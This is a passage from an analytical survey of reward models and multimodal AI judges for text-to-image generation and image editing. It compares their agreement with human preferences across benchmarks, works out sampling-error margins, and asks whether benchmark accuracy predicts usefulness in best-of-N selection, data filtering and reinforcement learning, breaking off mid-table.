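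Averaging better measures how often a judge is right when it sees each pair once in random order. The stricter rule measures how often developers can rely on the judge's choice regardless of order. Publishing $b$ alongside the average would provide both measures. Reward models that score each image separately, such as EditReward, have no order effect.

### Prompts and score ranges

A judge's accuracy depends on both the model and the prompt. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* compares its own prompts, which have detailed criteria for each score, with the prompts from EditScore. The test used the benchmark's single-image tasks and three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

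| Model | EditScore prompts | EditReward-Compass prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.1 | 58.0 |

The largest gain the paper reports is 12.93 points, for the 8B model, but the averages in its table differ by 12.69. The 8B model is no better than the 4B model with the EditScore prompts but scores three points higher with the others.

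Ties probably explain part of this. With the EditScore prompts, the 8B model scored only 12.0% on consistency. If it had given no ties, it would have ranked 88% of pairs wrongly, so the benchmark almost certainly counts equal scores as errors. More detailed criteria may lead a judge to give fewer ties, and may also bring its scores closer to the annotators' preferences, but accuracy alone doesn't separate the two effects.

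Letting a model reason at length before it answers can affect its score as much as the prompt does. On the same benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 60.0% without this reasoning and 70.5% with it, but the very small Qwen3.5-2B hardly improved.

Examples in the prompt can make a judge less accurate. When Huang and colleagues added two example edits and their human scores to the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's non-tie accuracy fell from 13.1% to 6.1%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 24.3% to 19.8%. The researchers found that the judges' scores moved towards those in the examples.

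Luo and colleagues also tested different score ranges. The table gives overall accuracy on EditScore-ERB in per cent. They did not report a result for GPT-5 with the widest range.

| Model | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–25 | 0–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 75.5 | – |
| EditScore-7B | 60.5 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 62.9 |

A wider scoring scale should produce fewer ties. If two edits got unrelated scores spread evenly over the scale, they would tie one time in 11 on a scale from 0 to 10, and one time in 26 on a scale from 0 to 25. Getting half of the newly separated pairs right would add 2.6 points to strict accuracy. GPT-5 gained 2.5 points on the wider scale and EditScore-7B gained 5.4, so fewer ties could account for much of the improvement.

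Ties can't account for the fall in accuracy at 0–30, where they should be slightly rarer still. Luo and colleagues suggest that a very wide range makes the score harder to predict. They chose 0–25 using results from the benchmark itself, so the accuracies they report with that range may be slightly too high.

### Which gaps exceed sampling error

Any benchmark contains only a sample of the pairs a reward model could meet. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is

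$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is ±2.7 percentage points. The margin on the gap between two models is usually different, because both answer the same pairs and often make the same mistakes. Only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If $d$ is the share of such pairs and $\Delta$ is the gap, the margin on the gap is about

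$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Two models that are each right 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would have $d = 37.5\%$. The published results don't include $d$, so the table assumes 30%, which allows for some shared mistakes. All figures are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Gap | Margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B with four runs and with one, EditScore-ERB | 6.8 | ±3.0 | Yes |
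| EditScore-72B with four runs and GPT-5, EditScore-ERB | 0.8 | ±3.1 | No |
| GPT-4.1 with scores from 0–25 and from 0–10, EditScore-ERB | 1.4 | ±3.1 | No |
| EditReward and GPT-5, EditReward-ERB | 0.6 | ±4.9 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, text-to-image in MMRB2 | 3.9 | ±3.4 | Yes, narrowly |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, editing in MMRB2 | 1.1 | ±3.4 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, EditReward-Compass | 8.2 | ±2.2 | Yes |
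| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, EditReward-Compass | 1.7 | ±2.3 | No |

There is therefore no good evidence that either editing reward model in the table outperforms GPT-5 on its own developers' benchmark, where each has a narrow lead. EditReward leads by about three groups out of 484. The 12.7-point effect of changing the prompt is far larger than any plausible sampling error.

These margins are too narrow for EditScore-ERB because each ranking supplies about eight pairs, which aren't independent. If results within a ranking had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would be about 30% wider. A better method is to resample whole rankings and recalculate the gap each time.

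Luo and colleagues resampled individual pairs instead. In five of nine comparisons between EditScore and Qwen2.5-VL, the gap they report lies outside its own 95% interval, so the gap and the interval can't both come from the same results. For the 7B models, they report an overall gap of 22.7 points with an interval from 7.0 to 14.9.

The paper also has two tables of results for the same models on the same benchmark, with different numbers and no explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 43.5% on consistency in one and 51.0% in the other. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because both tables cover the same 890 pairs. A change in the prompt, the model version or the handling of ties might explain it.

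## How closely current reward models agree with people

On MMRB2, the best reward models choose the image people preferred about 75% of the time, in both text-to-image generation and editing. On benchmarks with easier pairs, they do so about 85% of the time. Judges held the top places on MMRB2 when it came out in December 2025, but since August 2026 two teams have published small trained reward models that do about as well.

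### Text-to-image results on MMRB2

Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of reward model when they released MMRB2, and Kan and colleagues tested newer models eight months later. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on the 1,000 text-to-image pairs.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Date of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Judge | 74.4 | December 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Judge | 72.7 | August 2026 |
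| RubricRM-Gen-9B | Trained | 72.0 | August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 70.8 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 70.5 | December 2025 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | Trained | 69.2 | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 67.5 | August 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Judge | 66.3 | August 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 60.3 | December 2025 |
| HPSv3 | Trained | 60.2 | December 2025 |
| PickScore | Trained | 58.6 | December 2025 |
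| HPSv2 | Trained | 54.7 | December 2025 |
| ImageReward | Trained | 54.0 | December 2025 |

Judges have improved quickly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. The best open judge in the December test, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 64.1%, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 72.7% in August. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models, although benchmarks commonly use it. Wu and colleagues also used it to grade the edits in their data-filtering experiment.

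Small gaps between a December result and an August result mean little, because the two teams got different scores for the same models. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, scored 62.0% in the first test and 66.6% in the second. GPT-5.4 may therefore be no worse than GPT-5 at this task.

Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 74.4% for text-to-image and 74.9% for editing. Hu and colleagues had reported the same scores for Gemini 3 Pro, and the two papers' figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also identical. The Gemini 3.1 Pro figures are probably Gemini 3 Pro's, so the table leaves them out.

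### Did the older models learn from outdated images?

ImageReward and HPSv2 did only slightly better than guessing on MMRB2. Hu and colleagues suggest that both models were trained on pictures from early systems, such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, and are less accurate on the output of newer ones.

If that is right, older reward models should do well on older pictures. Kan and colleagues tested several models on both MMRB2 and GenAI-Bench (votes). The pictures in GenAI-Bench come from image models released between 2021 and 2024. The table gives the tested models' accuracy in per cent.

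| Model | Release dates of the image models in its training data | GenAI-Bench (votes) | MMRB2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 2021–2022 | 68.8 | 55.0 | −13.8 |
| PickScore | 2022–2023 | 70.0 | 57.6 | −12.4 |
| HPSv3 | 2021–2025 | 70.9 | 60.2 | −10.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Not applicable | 64.2 | 67.5 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not applicable | 65.8 | 70.8 | +5.0 |

All three trained reward models beat both judges on the older pictures and lose to them on MMRB2. Faulty votes in GenAI-Bench don't explain the reversal, because the trained models also lead on the votes that experts verified (78.1% to 81.0%, compared with 74.2% and 75.3% for the judges). The harder pairs in MMRB2 don't fully explain it either, because they should have lowered the judges' scores too.

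The pattern fits the explanation, but the age of the pictures is unlikely to be the only cause. HPSv3's training data includes images from models as recent as 2025, yet its accuracy fell only two or three points less than that of the older reward models. RubricRM-Gen-9B, whose developers also drew on HPSv3's training data, fell only 2.1 points, from 74.1% on GenAI-Bench to 72.0% on MMRB2. Its training data also included newer pictures, but it started from a much stronger general model, Qwen3.5-9B.

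Starting from a strong model doesn't guarantee a strong reward model. The 2026 version of UnifiedReward also starts from Qwen3.5-9B, but it scored 57.9% on MMRB2, while Qwen3.5-9B itself scored 66.3% as a judge without any special training.

The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and voters. Some of MMRB2's prompts call for world knowledge or reasoning, which small reward models may lack. Its annotators rated how faithfully each image followed the text before choosing between them, while visitors to a voting site may give more weight to looks. PickScore, at least, tends to favour the more attractive picture. A cleaner test would generate new pictures for the GenAI-Bench prompts and collect votes the same way as before.

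VQAScore uses a general model's own probabilities to score how well a picture matches the prompt, without any training on preferences. In the test by Hu and colleagues, VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.3% on MMRB2, and HPSv3, which they list as built on the same model, scored 60.2%. The difference is within sampling error, even though HPSv3's training set has more than a million human comparisons.

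### Editing results on four benchmarks

The next table compares judges and trained reward models on four editing benchmarks, again in per cent. The first three columns come from Kan and colleagues, and the last from *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass*, published in May 2026. Scores on EditReward-ERB are low because a model must get every relation in a group of edits right.

| Model | Kind | MMRB2 | EditScore-ERB (overall preference) | EditReward-ERB | EditReward-Compass |
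|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge | 74.9 (probably Gemini 3 Pro) | 84.1 | 45.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Judge | 73.7 | 84.2 | 43.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge | 71.7 | 81.4 | 44.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Judge | 68.5 | 76.3 | 42.5 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Judge | 63.4 | 79.6 | 40.9 | 46.5 |
| RubricRM-Edit-9B | Trained | 75.4 | 87.7 | 46.4 | – |
| EditReward | Trained | 67.2 (single-image edits) | 80.4 | 38.4 | 56.0 |
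| EditScore-7B | Trained | 55.6 | 65.9 | 28.8 | 49.1 |

On EditReward-Compass, Gemini 3 Flash scores 72.7%, and the open model Qwen3.6-27B scores 71.8% when it reasons before answering. GPT-4.1, a year-old commercial model, scores 66.1%, which is at least ten points higher than both trained reward models.

### Why the results for EditReward conflict

In September 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that EditReward agreed with 65.7% of the editing votes in GenAI-Bench, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5. EditReward also led on AURORA-Bench, by 63.6% to 47.3%. Three months later, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5 led on MMRB2's single-image edits, by 74.3% to 67.2%. All three gaps are too large to be sampling error.

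The papers tested different versions of EditReward, but this explains little of the difference in their results. The version that scored 65.7% was built on the general model MiMo-VL, while Hu and colleagues tested one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Qwen version still scored 64.0% on GenAI-Bench, 4.4 points more than GPT-5.

The way researchers questioned the judges is a more likely cause. On the two-edit items in EditReward-ERB, GPT-5 scored 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6% when Wu and colleagues tested them. When Kan and colleagues had judges reason about both edits before choosing one, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.5%. Even Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 68.4%. The two tests used different judges, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the same year as GPT-5, and a newer or larger model seems unlikely to account for a 20-point difference. If the first test understated how well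 judges agree with people on EditReward-ERB, it may have done the same on GenAI-Bench, where judges also had to recognise when voters saw no difference.

Agreement probably also depends on which methods produced the edits. Those in GenAI-Bench come from older methods, which often failed in obvious ways, so a small specialised model can judge many of them correctly. MMRB2 has edits from GPT-image-1 and Gemini, whose faults are subtler, and EditReward's training data includes no edits from either.

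Wu and colleagues tested EditReward on 438 expert-labeled pairs of edits to photographs from Open Images, a source they had not used in training. Half the pairs or slightly more involved changes to text, and the rest involved changes to the picture's style. EditReward scored 46.8% and GPT-4o scored 41.7%. This is mild evidence that EditReward's ability carries over to new pictures, but GPT-4o is a weak baseline.

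EditReward's 56.0% on EditReward-Compass is worse than it first appears, because it covers only instruction following and visual quality. EditReward gives no consistency score, while the judges' averages include consistency, on which they did worse than on instruction following. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average about 80%, which widens its lead over EditReward from 18 points to about 24. Many of the benchmark's requests need reasoning or world knowledge, which EditReward's training data rarely covers.

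EditReward consistently beats the general model it was trained from. On MMRB2's single-image edits, training raised accuracy from 57.8% to 67.2%, slightly above the 66.4% of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open judge several times its size. EditReward takes about a quarter of a second per edit, so it is practical for scoring tens of thousands of images. The best judges, however, agree with people more often on recent edits.

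### RubricRM: criteria written for each request

RubricRM narrows the gap between trained reward models and the best judges. It writes criteria for each request, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, then adds up the weighted scores. Kan and colleagues trained separate versions for text-to-image generation and editing, in two stages.

First, the model learned to imitate the criteria and scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written. Then came reinforcement learning. With the criteria held fixed, the model scored the two images and received the reward

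$$R = \sum_i w_i\, b_i\, \phi_i, \qquad b_i = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_i^{\text{model}} - \Delta_i^{\text{example}}|}{8},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the first image's score minus the second's. The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if the model and the example agree on which image is better, 0.6 if exactly one of them has a tie, and 0.1 if they disagree.

Suppose the example scores the first image 4 and the second 2 for "the hat is gone". A model that scores them 3 and 2 gets a reward of 0.875, one that scores both 3 gets 0.45, and one that scores them 2 and 3 gets 0.06. The model is therefore rewarded for judging each criterion correctly, even when a wrong judgement would have led to the right overall choice.

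Most of the improvement came from the first training stage, imitation. It raised accuracy on MMRB2's editing pairs from 64.4% to 73.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 75.4%. On the text-to-image pairs, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.3% after imitation and to 72.0% after reinforcement learning.

Kan and colleagues took their editing preferences from EditReward-Data, the same human labels Wu and colleagues had used. Training on these labels added about 11 points to RubricRM's starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, and about 9 to EditReward's, so a large part of RubricRM's lead over EditReward comes from a better starting model. Trained reward models can also fall behind quickly as newer models start out better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.9% as a judge on these editing pairs, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4o, and that gain is about as much as a round of training on human labels adds.

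RubricRM leads the best judge on MMRB2 by half a point, which is no evidence of a real difference. Matching that judge is still notable for a model with 9 billion parameters. However, RubricRM needs two images together as input, which is less convenient for training methods that score a whole group of images.

### CheckDistill: a checklist the model no longer needs

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CheckDistill*, wanted a reward model that scores one edit at a time without writing out its reasoning. To build the training data, they used Gemini 3 Flash to turn each source image and instruction into a checklist before giving it any edits. For an instruction to delete a comment from a screenshot and change the number of likes, for example, the checklist covers whether each change was made and whether everything else stayed the same. Gemini then scored every edit against the checklist. The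 researchers removed edits whose scores contradicted people's preferences, which left about 40,000 examples.

During training, one copy of the model saw the checklist and Gemini's findings, while another saw only the images and the instruction. The second copy learned to match the predictions of the first, and only this second copy remains in the finished reward model. It gives four scores from 0 to 9, for instruction following ($S_{IF}$), preservation of the edited object's other attributes ($S_{AP}$), preservation of the rest of the picture ($S_{CP}$) and visual quality ($S_{PQ}$), and combines them as

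$$R = (0.4\,S_{IF} + 0.35\,S_{AP} + 0.25\,S_{CP})^{0.8} \times S_{PQ}^{0.2}.$$

Each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. Because scores can be fractional, two edits rarely tie.

CheckDistill, also built on Qwen3.5-9B, scored 72.3% on MMRB2's editing pairs. It produces about 10 tokens per edit, whereas a version that wrote out its checklist and reasoning needed about 700 and scored 67.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the same experimental setting reached 69.7%, so much of the gain over the starting model comes from the data rather than from removing the checklist.

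Cai and colleagues report that CheckDistill beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by eight points on MMRB2. But their figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 64.3%, about ten points below what Hu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro, and their 56.6% for GPT-4.1 is almost twelve points below the earlier 68.2%. Their figures are probably lower because the judges had to score each edit separately, as CheckDistill does, instead of comparing the two. The eight-point lead is relevant to developers who need separate scores, but CheckDistill agrees with people roughly as often as GPT-5, which scored 73.8% when it compared the edits directly.

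### Do teams' models do best on their own benchmarks?

A team that publishes both a reward model and a benchmark could unintentionally favour its own model, for instance by using the same kinds of request in the training data and the benchmark. The results for EditScore, EditReward and FIRM only partly support this suspicion.

EditScore comes closer to GPT-4.1 on its own benchmark, EditScore-ERB, than on EditReward-Compass. On EditScore-ERB, Luo and colleagues measured 65.9% accuracy for EditScore-7B and 70.5% for GPT-4.1, a gap of 4.6 points. On EditReward-Compass, the gap between GPT-4.1 and the EditScore model with the same base model as EditScore-7B is 17 points. The largest EditScore model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 76.3% on EditScore-ERB when four runs were averaged, 0.8 points above GPT-5. With a single run it reached 70.3%, 0.2 points below GPT-4.1, whose scores EditScore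 was trained on.

EditReward, from another team, beats EditScore on EditScore's own benchmark. Kan and colleagues list 80.4% for EditReward on overall preference, and Cai and colleagues list 79.2%, compared with 69.0% for an 8-billion-parameter EditScore. Ties account for some of the gap, but even the averaged 72-billion-parameter EditScore is about three points behind.

EditReward may have an advantage on EditScore-ERB because its training data overlaps with the benchmark. EditScore-ERB takes its requests from GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, and EditReward's training data includes 606 requests from GEdit-Bench and 737 from ImgEdit-Bench. Five of the six image models used to make that data also appear in EditScore-ERB. EditReward has therefore probably learned from human ratings of other edits of the same pictures. RubricRM-Edit and CheckDistill share this advantage because they were trained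 on parts of the same data. All three models' high scores on EditScore-ERB are weaker evidence than they look. The same overlap may affect MMRB2 slightly, since about a third of its editing requests come from Emu Edit, the largest source of EditReward's training data. EditReward-Compass is the cleanest test of the four for these models because its requests are newly written.

EditReward has almost no advantage on its own benchmark, EditReward-ERB. The MiMo-VL version scored 38.4%, 0.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Qwen version scored 36.8%, below both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. EditReward's leads on GenAI-Bench and AURORA-Bench were far larger. When Kan and colleagues tested judges by direct comparison, even Qwen3-VL-8B beat EditReward's published score.

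FIRM's models also come second on FIRM-Bench, behind Gemini 3 Pro. For image editing, Zhao and colleagues report an average error of 0.62 for FIRM-Edit-8B and 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. For text-to-image, they report 0.51 for FIRM-Gen-8B, 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

FIRM-Edit-8B scores whether an edit carries out the instruction about as well as Gemini does, with an error of 0.53 against Gemini's 0.54. It is weaker on consistency, with an error of 0.73 against Gemini's 0.57. Zhao and colleagues built it from Qwen3-VL-8B, which had a consistency error of 1.12, so training did reduce that error.

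The reward model in R²LR, published by Huang and colleagues in November 2026, has the largest lead on a team's own test. It was about 21 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on reference-based edits, though ties inflate this gap. The task is narrower than ordinary editing, and the model's training data included 20,000 examples that people had scored on the same four qualities. A specialised model should do well in those conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would compare on everyday edits.

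### Which quality is hardest to judge

Four tests report Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy separately for different qualities of an edit. They disagree about which one is hardest.

| Test | Instruction following | Consistency | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-ERB, August 2026 | 87.7 | 71.6 | – |
| EditScore-ERB, October 2026 | 66.3 | 75.7 | – |
| EditReward-Compass, May 2026 | 83.2 | 60.0 | 44.6 |
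| R²LR's test, pairs without human ties, November 2026 | 55.1 | 71.6 | 42.7 |

The first two rows are the most surprising because their results differ even though the judge and benchmark are the same. Consistency looks harder to judge than instruction following in the test by Kan and colleagues, but easier in the one by Cai and colleagues. Accuracy on instruction following differs by 21 points between the two tests. If Gemini scored each edit separately in the second test, it may often have given two edits the same score for instruction following, which would count as an error. How researchers question a judge can therefore change which quality it appears to judge less accurately.

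Most other results on EditScore-ERB agree with the August test. All eight judges that Kan and colleagues tested were less accurate on consistency than on instruction following, by 16 to 21 points. In the original test by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5 judged consistency correctly in only 53.8% of pairs that involved adding, removing or replacing an object, compared with 74.1% for changes of background and similar edits. The specialists who labelled the benchmark also agreed less about consistency when they worked alone, so some of the difficulty may come from the comparisons themselves.

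The order is reversed for reference-based edits. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about preservation of the source picture in 81.7% of pairs, but about instruction following in only 52.6% and use of the reference picture in 46.9%. One plausible reason is that image models often damage the source picture badly in this task, which makes the better edit easy to spot. Before the researchers improved it, Qwen-Image, which supplied some of the edits, scored lower on preservation than on any other quality.

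Models are least accurate on visual quality in both tests that measure it separately. Ties again explain part of this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores are below the 50% that guessing would give. They don't explain all of it, because R²LR's own reward model almost never gives ties and was also weakest on visual quality (69.4%, against 84.0% for preservation). People also find it harder to agree on visual quality, as the EditReward-ERB labels show.

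On EditReward-Compass, however, trained reward models did better than most judges on visual quality. EditReward scored 63.7%, while the best judge, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning, scored 58.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.6%. The comparison used fewer than 150 pairs, so EditReward's lead over Qwen could be chance. Its lead over Gemini would disappear if Gemini had tied on 38% of the pairs and those ties had been broken at random. Training on human ratings may still help most with visual quality, where a written instruction gives a judge little to check.

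## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness

A benchmark has predictive validity if the reward models that score higher on it also give better results in use. The best test would be to use several reward models with different benchmark scores for the same job, keep everything else fixed, and have people judge the resulting images. Few published experiments do this. Most use another model instead of people to judge the images, and some test only one reward model, which can show that the reward model is useful but not that its benchmark score predicted its usefulness.

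### Best-of-N selection

In theory, accuracy should predict results in best-of-N selection quite well. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's score is the quality plus a random, bell-shaped error. The correlation $\rho$ between score and quality then depends only on pairwise accuracy $A$, and the average gain from keeping the highest-scoring candidate depends on $\rho$:

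$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big), \qquad \text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_N.$$

Here $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for eight draws. A perfect reward model would gain $1.42\sigma$, one with 75% accuracy about $1.0\sigma$, and one with 60% accuracy only $0.44\sigma$. The relevant accuracy is accuracy on pairs of outputs from the same model.

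Hu and colleagues tested the prediction for MMRB2. Seven judges each chose among eight candidates by comparing them in a knockout tournament. The experiment covered all four of MMRB2's tasks, with a stronger and a weaker model generating the candidates for each. The editing requests came from GEdit-Bench, and the text-to-image requests came from a 2024 prompt set by Li and colleagues that is also called GenAI-Bench but is unrelated to the GenAI-Bench votes.

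A judge's accuracy on MMRB2 had a correlation above 0.8 with the score of the outputs it chose, for every task and model. When GPT-5 chose among the outputs of the image model FLUX, FLUX's score on the GenAI-Bench prompts rose from 73% to 79%. Scores also rose for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

However, the experiment used only seven judges, and a correlation of 0.8 from seven points has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.97. Chance is unlikely to explain all eight correlations, but they are not independent because they come from the same judges. A high correlation is also easier to get when the judges differ widely in ability, so it doesn't show that MMRB2 scores can identify the more useful of two judges a few points apart. The experiment included no trained reward models, so it doesn't show whether 67% accuracy from EditReward is as useful as 67% from a judge.

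The other objection is that each task's own metrics, not people, scored the chosen outputs. Hu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as selectors because benchmarks often use them as graders, which reduces the risk of a model grading its own choices. But a selector can still score higher if it misses the same flaws as the grader.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with OmniGen2, FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, using EditScore-7B to choose among each model's edits. Averaging four EditScore runs, which raises its accuracy on its own benchmark, also led to better choices. OmniGen2 improved the most and Qwen-Image-Edit the least, which the researchers attribute to Qwen-Image-Edit's earlier training. This fits the formula, since a model whose outputs vary little in quality has a small $\sigma$, and choosing among them can improve results only slightly.

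A general model graded these edits too. Neither study had people judge the selected images, so the objection to automatic grading remains unanswered for best-of-N selection.

### Data filtering

GPT-4o's detailed grades on GEdit-Bench, out of 10, show where the improvement came from when Wu and colleagues filtered training data with EditReward.

| Training examples | Instruction following | Visual quality | Overall | Overall, Chinese instructions |
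|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 7.13 | 7.00 | 6.44 | 6.98 |
| All 46,000 | 7.35 | 6.89 | 6.78 | 6.58 |
| Best 30,000 | 7.63 | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.89 |
| Best 20,000 | 7.85 | 6.93 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| Best 10,000 | 7.69 | 6.87 | 6.94 | 6.99 |

All of the gain was in instruction following. Visual quality fell slightly after training, whichever examples the editor learned from. With Chinese instructions, training on the full set made the editor worse, and training on the filtered set left its performance unchanged.

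The experiment has no control trained on 20,000 random examples. All three filtered sets beat the full set, which suggests that EditReward removed harmful examples, but a smaller set might have worked better for other reasons, such as less drift from the original editor. The experiment also tested only one reward model, so it can't show whether a more accurate one would have filtered better.

Pairwise accuracy may be the wrong measure for this use in any case. Filtering compares examples with different instructions, while a preference pair compares two edits made from the same instruction. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus $b(c)$ to every edit made for request $c$:

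$$r'(x,c) = r(x,c) + b(c).$$

The bonus cancels out in every preference pair, so its size doesn't affect accuracy. But a filter using $r'$ would keep too many examples of the requests with large bonuses. Training on pairs doesn't rule out such bonuses, because they also cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula.

EditReward's correlation of 36.18 on ImagenHub shows that its scores carry some information across requests. Wu and colleagues also trained a version to predict the human ratings directly, which should have put all requests on a common scale, but its correlation was only 13.40.

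### Reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison for editing. They trained OmniGen2 several times with the same method, changing only the source of the reward, and tested each editor on GEdit-Bench. The table shows the results alongside each reward model's accuracy on EditScore-ERB. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on overall preference (%) | Score of the trained editor |
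|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5 | 6.73 |
| EditScore-7B, four runs | 72.7 | 6.68 |
| EditScore on Qwen3-VL-8B, four runs | – | 6.89 |

The benchmark separates the weak reward models from the strong ones. It ranks EditScore-7B and GPT-4.1 in the opposite order from the training results, but the gap between the two models is small enough to be chance in both cases. Counting ties as errors may help the benchmark predict training results, since tied scores are useless in training.

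EditScore-7B's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B is probably real. Luo and colleagues estimate it at 0.28 points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.45. They calculated the interval by resampling the test edits, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Their other tests show how much the training method matters. With EditScore-7B still as the reward model, a newer version of the training algorithm raised the editor's score from 6.68 to 7.21. Increasing the group size from 12 edits to 16 then lowered it to 6.90. These changes are as large as the gap between using Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4.1 as the reward model, so results from different projects are weak evidence of which reward model is better.

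Zhao and colleagues compared three reward models in both editing and text-to-image training. In editing, the models with lower error on FIRM-Bench produced better editors. FIRM-Edit-8B had the lowest average error (0.62), and its editor scored highest on GEdit-Bench (7.84). Qwen3-VL-8B had an error of 0.87 and its editor scored 7.69, while Qwen3-VL-32B had an error of 0.90 and its editor scored 7.65. Without this training, the editor scored 7.54.

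The match was weaker in text-to-image. FIRM-Gen-8B again had the lowest error and gave the best results on all five tests. But Qwen3-VL-32B, which had a lower error than Qwen3-VL-8B (0.54 versus 0.63), produced a worse image model on three of the five. On GenEval, for example, the image model trained with Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.70, and the one trained with Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.76. A lower benchmark error therefore did not always mean a better image model, at least by these automatic tests.

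### Reinforcement learning judged by people

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence with human ratings. They trained four reward models from the same general model, with labels of increasing quality, and used each to train models for reference-based image editing. The first reward model learned from an open model's raw scores. For the second, they corrected systematic bias in those scores. For the third, they also removed the least reliable scores. For the fourth, they gave the open model human-scored examples as a guide, had it re-score the doubtful examples, and restored about 24,000 of those.

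The table shows each reward model's accuracy on pairs that humans did not judge as ties, then the average ratings of the edits, from 0 to 5. GPT-5.6-Terra graded edits from two editors, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-klein.

| Labels for the reward model | Accuracy (%) | Qwen-Image, graded by GPT-5.6-Terra | FLUX.2-klein, graded by GPT-5.6-Terra | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2.92 | 3.69 | 2.15 |
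| Raw scores | 71.6 | 3.55 | 3.97 | 2.64 |
| Corrected | 75.6 | 3.94 | 4.02 | 2.89 |
| Corrected and filtered | 76.3 | 4.34 | 4.05 | 2.99 |
| Corrected, with doubtful examples re-scored | 77.2 | 4.37 | 4.13 | 3.78 |

The four reward models rank in the same order by accuracy, automatic grades and human ratings. A random ordering of four models would match a given order one time in 24, so this agreement is some evidence that benchmark scores predict usefulness. It may still be partly luck, because the last two gaps in the accuracy ranking are each less than a point on a test of 1,000 pairs.

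The measures improved by different amounts. The last step added 0.9 points of accuracy and less than 0.1 to either automatic grade, but it raised the human rating by almost 0.8, nearly half of the total gain from training. Someone relying on the automatic grades alone would have seen little reason to take this step.

In the small user study, twenty people each rated ten cases for every editor. That should give 200 ratings per editor, but the published averages are consistent with 90. Ninety ratings are enough to make the last step convincing, but too few to distinguish an average of 2.89 from one of 2.99.

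Ban and colleagues offer larger-scale human evidence for text-to-image generation. They trained FLUX.2-dev with a reward that combines a model of human preference with checklists for each prompt, then entered the trained model on Arena's public leaderboard, where users vote without knowing which model made which picture. Its rating was 69 points above the original model's, which means users would choose its picture over the original's about 60% of the time. A second image model, Ideogram-4, gained about 20 points, which means users would choose its picture over the original's roughly 53% of the time.

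These votes show that training on a learned reward can produce pictures people prefer. They don't test a benchmark's predictions, because the study didn't compare reward models with different accuracies. The voters also came from the same site that supplied the reward model's training votes, so other users might see a smaller improvement.

### Score variance

One result from Luo and colleagues suggests that a reward model's usefulness for training depends on more than its accuracy. They trained two versions of EditScore-7B on the same edits, one with scores from GPT-4.1 and the other with scores from GPT-5, then used each version to train OmniGen2.

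| | GPT-4.1's labels | GPT-5's labels |
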